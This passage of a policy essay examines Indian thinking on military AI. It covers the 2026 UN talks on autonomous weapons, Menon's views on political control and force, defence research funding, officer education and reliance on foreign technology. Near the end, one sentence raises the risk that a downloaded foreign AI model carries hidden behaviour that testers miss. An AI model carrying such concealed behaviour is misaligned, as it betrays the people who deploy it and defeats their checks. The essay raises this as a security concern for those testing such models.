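Russia, like India, considers existing law sufficient. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate told a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria replied that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The disagreement between India and Takshashila supports Austria's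 argument. Both accept that people must control autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether the drone over the road may attack without further approval. Existing law has not settled that question, and a treaty could.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. These are always military, unlike a bridge or a house that becomes a target because of how the enemy uses it. The ICRC also urged states not to weaken or narrow the expert group's definition.

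The ICRC's rules would sort weapons differently from Takshashila's. The ICRC might allow a drone that spends hours over open sea looking for warships, although it does badly under Takshashila's loitering test. It would ban a drone that hunts individual soldiers for five minutes, which does better on that test. The ICRC's rules seem to address the real danger better, because a warship is hard to confuse with anything civilian, while a machine may easily fail to recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender. Takshashila's separate rule for land warfare covers surrender, but it depends on a working link to an operator.

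India's best objection to a treaty is that it might bind India more tightly than its rivals. Madhavan points out that China officially supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, yet has strong incentives to develop them and might share them with Pakistan. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. If India cannot check what either country's software does, their support for a treaty offers it little reassurance.

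### The talks in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report includes the definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute. Italy's delegate said that under the report people exercise control "directly or indirectly", which appears to leave room for India's view.

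India asked the coming review conference to endorse the report and let the group keep deliberating, with time for states to compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations instead. Outside the CCW, 163 states backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

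The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how that proposal was weakened. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russia reportedly objected to both parts, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

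Members therefore agreed to elaborate an instrument over the next two years. Conference president Julien Thoni told reporters that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it permits under regulation, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Members left open whether the result will be legally binding, and any one of them can still block it, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The outcome is close to what India had requested, though elaborating an instrument goes a little further than deliberating.

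Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did that in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines, which Madhavan compares to primitive autonomous weapons because they kill without a human decision at the moment of attack. India never joined the landmine treaty. The Permanent Mission of India still defends the looser CCW protocol on mines, arguing that it respects the defence needs of states with long borders. India would probably also stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

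## What AI changes in war and how India should adapt

Menon's warning about machines overwhelming human wisdom concerned nuclear doctrine, but it rested on a view of war he had set out eight years earlier in *Military Education in India* (Menon, 2015). There he followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in distinguishing war, which is organised violence for political purposes and does not change in nature, from warfare, the fighting itself, which constantly changes with technology, politics and human ingenuity. On this view, AI belongs to warfare. It may change how armies find and attack targets without changing what a government can gain by attacking them.

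Menon thinks opponents usually counter a new weapon by using another technology or fighting differently. The better-armed side can therefore win most battles and still lose the war, as he thinks the United States did in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. He also described a "lethality revolution", in which roadside bombs and suicide bombers let small groups do damage that armies cannot reliably prevent, while news pictures spread fear of the attacks. Cheap armed drones have since given such groups another weapon.

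His American examples were all long wars in which the population's loyalty mattered more than firepower. They are weaker evidence about a missile exchange or a fight for a Himalayan ridge, where neither side has to win over civilians and better sensors may well decide the outcome.

Raman (2026), a Takshashila colleague, applies a similar idea to a more recent war, the conflict between the United States and Iran. *The War of Disruption* argues that a weaker country can prevail if it can withstand the first attack and keep harming its enemy until the enemy loses the political will to continue. Raman wants India to be able to do this against a stronger adversary, presumably China, while denying a weaker one, presumably Pakistan, the chance to claim parity.

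Menon also thinks politicians have to control more of the fighting than they once did. He wrote in 2020 that ministers in a nuclear-armed country can no longer set the objectives and leave the rest to the generals. They may have to put some targets off limits without their prior consent. AI could make it hard for ministers to consent to each target. If they took ten minutes over each one, a list of 100 would occupy them for nearly seventeen hours, and software could produce such a list every day. They would have to approve kinds of target in advance, so most of the political control would lie in rules that officials wrote before the war. India has already told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that decisions during design and planning can be enough control. If so, political control depends heavily on who writes those rules, and Menon has long complained about that part of the defence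 ministry's work.

### Political guidance and usable force

Menon's proposals for reforming the ministry concern defence in general. They do not discuss AI, and their application to it here is an inference.

In June 2020 Menon argued, in MP-IDSA's *Role of Political Guidance for Self-Reliance in Defence*, that India's armed forces lack political direction. The defence minister is supposed to issue a directive telling them what to prepare for, but in practice their own joint headquarters drafts it and the minister approves it. Because the three services compete for money, the draft tends to accommodate all of them. Menon wanted the government to begin with a National Security Strategy. In April 2018 it had assigned that task to a committee under the national security adviser, but two years later Menon had heard nothing of the result.

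Without such guidance, each service will probably buy AI for the war it already plans to fight. Menon thinks the army is planning for the wrong war, because its three strike corps exist to capture large areas of Pakistan, which could provoke a nuclear response. He calls this "deterrent" power, a threat that is very risky to carry out. He contrasts it with "useable" power, such as artillery and limited air strikes, which a government can employ at an acceptable political risk. He would shift money to useable power and to the navy.

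His priorities suggest that India should pay for AI software that finds targets for artillery, detects small Chinese land grabs in the Himalayas, and tracks the Chinese fishing and survey vessels that he thinks India could threaten in the Indian Ocean. It should spend little on software that helps tanks advance faster into Pakistan.

India's official AI programme does not settle these priorities. The government set up a Defence AI Council and a project agency in 2019, with about one billion rupees a year for projects. In October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched guidelines for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, covering reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These tests are sensible, but a planning tool for the strike corps could pass them all and still help plan a war that Menon thinks India should not fight.

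Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, showed the appeal of usable force and a problem with the category. India hit nine sites that it associated with terrorist groups, according to Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*. Over four days, the two countries used drones and cruise missiles extensively, and the fighting extended to strategic targets deep inside Pakistan. The opening strikes resemble Menon's example of usable force, the 2019 air strike on Balakot. But the risk depended on Pakistan's response, which India could not know in advance, as well as on India's choice of weapon.

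AI could make this mistake more tempting by making strikes seem to do little damage. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), Chauhan said in August 2025 that governments had become more willing to use force because short conflicts can now achieve political aims, and that precision strikes cause little collateral damage. He may be right about the damage from each strike, but the total also depends on how many strikes follow and where they land.

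### Shukla's case for using force

Raj Shukla, another retired lieutenant general, draws a much more confident lesson from the operation. He calls it an overwhelming success whose main result is that India has "re-discovered the utility of force". He argues that India's earlier "strategic restraint" after terrorist attacks amounted to inaction, and that the strikes called Pakistan's bluff.

Menon regards much of that restraint as an achievement, because it kept crises away from the nuclear threshold. He too calls Pakistan's nuclear threat a bluff, but he thinks India's is one as well. Both men accept that India may sometimes strike, and Menon wrote in 2020 that terrorism calls for an ability "to strike without posturing". They differ over how much a strike can achieve and how far India can control what follows.

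Shukla's position favours buying drones, sensors and software that let India hit more targets sooner, while Menon's gives more weight to systems that help leaders see what a strike has done, keep in touch with the other side and stop. The four days in May support Shukla on one point, since India struck a nuclear-armed country and the fighting ended without nuclear use. They do not show that Pakistan will stop supporting terrorist groups, the aim Menon had doubted in *The Strategy Trap*.

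Others want India to move faster for military reasons. Tara Kartha, a former member of the National Security Council Secretariat, told the German broadcaster DW that a drone attack on the Jammu air base in 2021 was India's first real wake-up call. She thinks the side that innovates and adapts its payloads and tactics faster will have the advantage. India has since held its largest drone warfare exercise, Cold Start. It shares its name with an army doctrine for attacking Pakistan, which Menon criticised in 2015 as a plan made without a realistic political context.

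### Paying for the technology

In the AI column, Menon wrote that to modernise its nuclear forces India needs money, civil-military fusion, home-grown capacity and technological cooperation with friendly countries, but he did not explain these needs. A column on defence research, published a few weeks later, discusses money and civil-military fusion in more detail.

Menon argued that the government would have to pay for most advanced military research because the results are uncertain and companies with safer ways to make money will not take the risk. The capital budget for defence research was about 128.5 billion rupees in 2023–24, and India spent only 0.7 per cent of its GDP on all research. He thought schemes for start-ups were useful but would not produce state-of-the-art technology. He saw more promise in moving scientists between universities and the government's defence research organisation,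 which has more than 50 laboratories.

His argument about companies fits fighter engines better than AI. A fighter engine has one main customer, while image-recognition software can also be sold to farmers, hospitals and car makers. Menon allowed for this in ThePrint's *India can be a major drone hub* (2024), where he noted that the government is the only market for drones unless they have multiple uses. The state may not need to pay for basic AI technology, but it would still have to pay for what civilian customers do not want, such as training data on Chinese vehicles, testing under radio jamming, and computers that work at high altitude.

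Menon also sounds less cautious in his column on drones than in the one on AI. He wrote that India could become a major producer of small and medium drones if it took risks, accepted losses and freed designers from bureaucratic interference. The two positions are compatible if the tolerance for failure depends on how much harm a failure would do. A crashed surveillance drone costs some money and its designers learn from it, but nobody can learn by trial and error how an AI system behaves in a nuclear crisis.

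PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* finds that defence fell from 17.1 per cent of central government spending in 2014–15 to 14.7 per cent in 2026–27. Defence spending still grew by 8.8 per cent a year, reaching about 2.75 times its 2014–15 level, before adjusting for inflation. *Atmanirbharta in Defence* (Wankhede, 2026), a study of the government's self-reliance policy, finds that production has risen and the range of suppliers has widened, but research investment has stagnated, skills are in short supply and India still depends on imports for critical technologies. This is roughly what Menon feared when he doubted that industry would fill the gap.

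### Staff and officers

India created a Department of Military Affairs around the start of 2020, under the Chief of Defence Staff, to bring military expertise into the defence ministry. In *Human Capital for the Department of Military Affairs*, Menon (2020) argued that the department would change little without the right people. He wanted senior staff to have relevant expertise and to stay for at least five years. Army and air force officers can rarely stay that long, because promotion requires them to leave for a command. Menon proposed copying the National Security Council Secretariat, which can hire outsiders and retired officials on contract and keep them for up to ten years.

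This is probably his most useful proposal for AI. A military AI system needs new data and repeated testing for as long as it is in service, and an official who moves on after two years may never see how it performs. Contracts would also let the ministry hire engineers who don't want to join the civil service, though it would have to compete with technology companies on pay. But the department's remit excludes capital acquisitions, which are the largest purchases, so the ministry would need similar experts in its acquisition wing.

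Menon's criticism of military education is harder to apply. In his 2015 article, first given as a lecture at Singapore's RSIS in 2014, he complained that India trains officers well in tactics and technology but poorly in strategy and politics. About 80 per cent of cadets at the National Defence Academy took science degrees with almost no social science. Only 15 to 20 per cent of officers went on to the staff college. Dedicated study of national strategy came after 28 to 32 years of service, at a college with about 60 places a year for Indian officers. He wanted courses to move from technology towards the humanities as officers rose in rank.

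Menon began with a case from Kashmir in 2010, when soldiers killed three civilians and passed them off as terrorists. The killings set off months of protests in which more than 100 people died. A court martial later sentenced the soldiers' commanding officer to life in prison. Menon thought the motive was probably a unit award that depended partly on the number of terrorists killed, and the army kept that award.

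The same thing could happen with AI. If an army judges a targeting system by how many militants it finds, engineers will tune it to flag more people, some of them civilians. An officer who understands the politics of Kashmir is more likely to question the measure, but also needs to know enough statistics to understand the system's error rate. Suppose the system examines 10,000 people, of whom 10 are militants, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of both groups. It will flag about 10 militants and 100 civilians. A general with no technical training might hear "99 per cent accurate" and approve the list. Menon wanted senior officers to understand technology and politics equally well, so his plan allows for statistical training, but shifting senior courses towards the humanities could easily leave too little time for it.

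Reform of the armed forces has been slow in other ways. The new department's tasks included setting up theatre commands, in which one officer controls the army, navy and air force in a region. Pant and Ankit K report that Prime Minister Narendra Modi again stressed the need for these commands at a commanders' conference in Kolkata in 2025. They think earlier attempts at joint working brought limited results. The idea was still in dispute in July 2026. *Theatre Command for India* (Naik and Raja, 2026) includes an essay called "The Theatre Command Fallacy". AI makes the delay more harmful, because three services that buy separately may end up with systems that cannot share data.

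### Between the United States and China

Menon expects the nuclear rivalry between India and China to intensify as part of a wider confrontation between the West and China and Russia. He cites declassified CIA papers showing that China supplied Pakistan with the design of a nuclear weapon that China had tested at Lop Nor. This leaves the United States as India's obvious partner.

The cooperation Menon suggested on the launch pledge would be easy in one respect, because neither country would have to hand over technology. He was much less hopeful about cooperation that requires sharing technology. He supported joint work under the two governments' initiative on emerging technology, but thought American companies would never share the core knowledge behind their most important products. The United States, or any other supplier, could therefore "keep India strategically dependent". In the drone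 column, he took India's purchase of 31 American Predator drones as a sign that India could not yet make such aircraft itself.

Karnad also worries about dependence and describes India as begging for jet engines and other military technology. He thinks India negotiated away its leverage in the 2008 civil nuclear agreement with the United States. Menon's remedy is research. He wanted India to develop a fighter engine at almost any cost and otherwise to concentrate on technologies within its reach, including surveillance and armed drones.

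AI falls on both sides of that division. Indian engineers can build a small model that recognises tanks in drone footage. But the most capable general models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, and training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips that India does not make. If the armed forces use a foreign model over the internet, its owner can cut them off during a war and may learn what they are asking. Running a downloaded model on their own machines removes both risks, but the model could still contain flaws or hidden behaviour that Indian testers miss. That is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of any system meant for use against China.

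Losing a chip supplier would hurt India more slowly, because the chips it already has would keep working. A stockpile would keep military systems running for some years. Menon's approach to the fighter engine would be a poor guide for chips, since a factory for the most advanced ones needs foreign machinery, and India would still depend on whoever supplied it.
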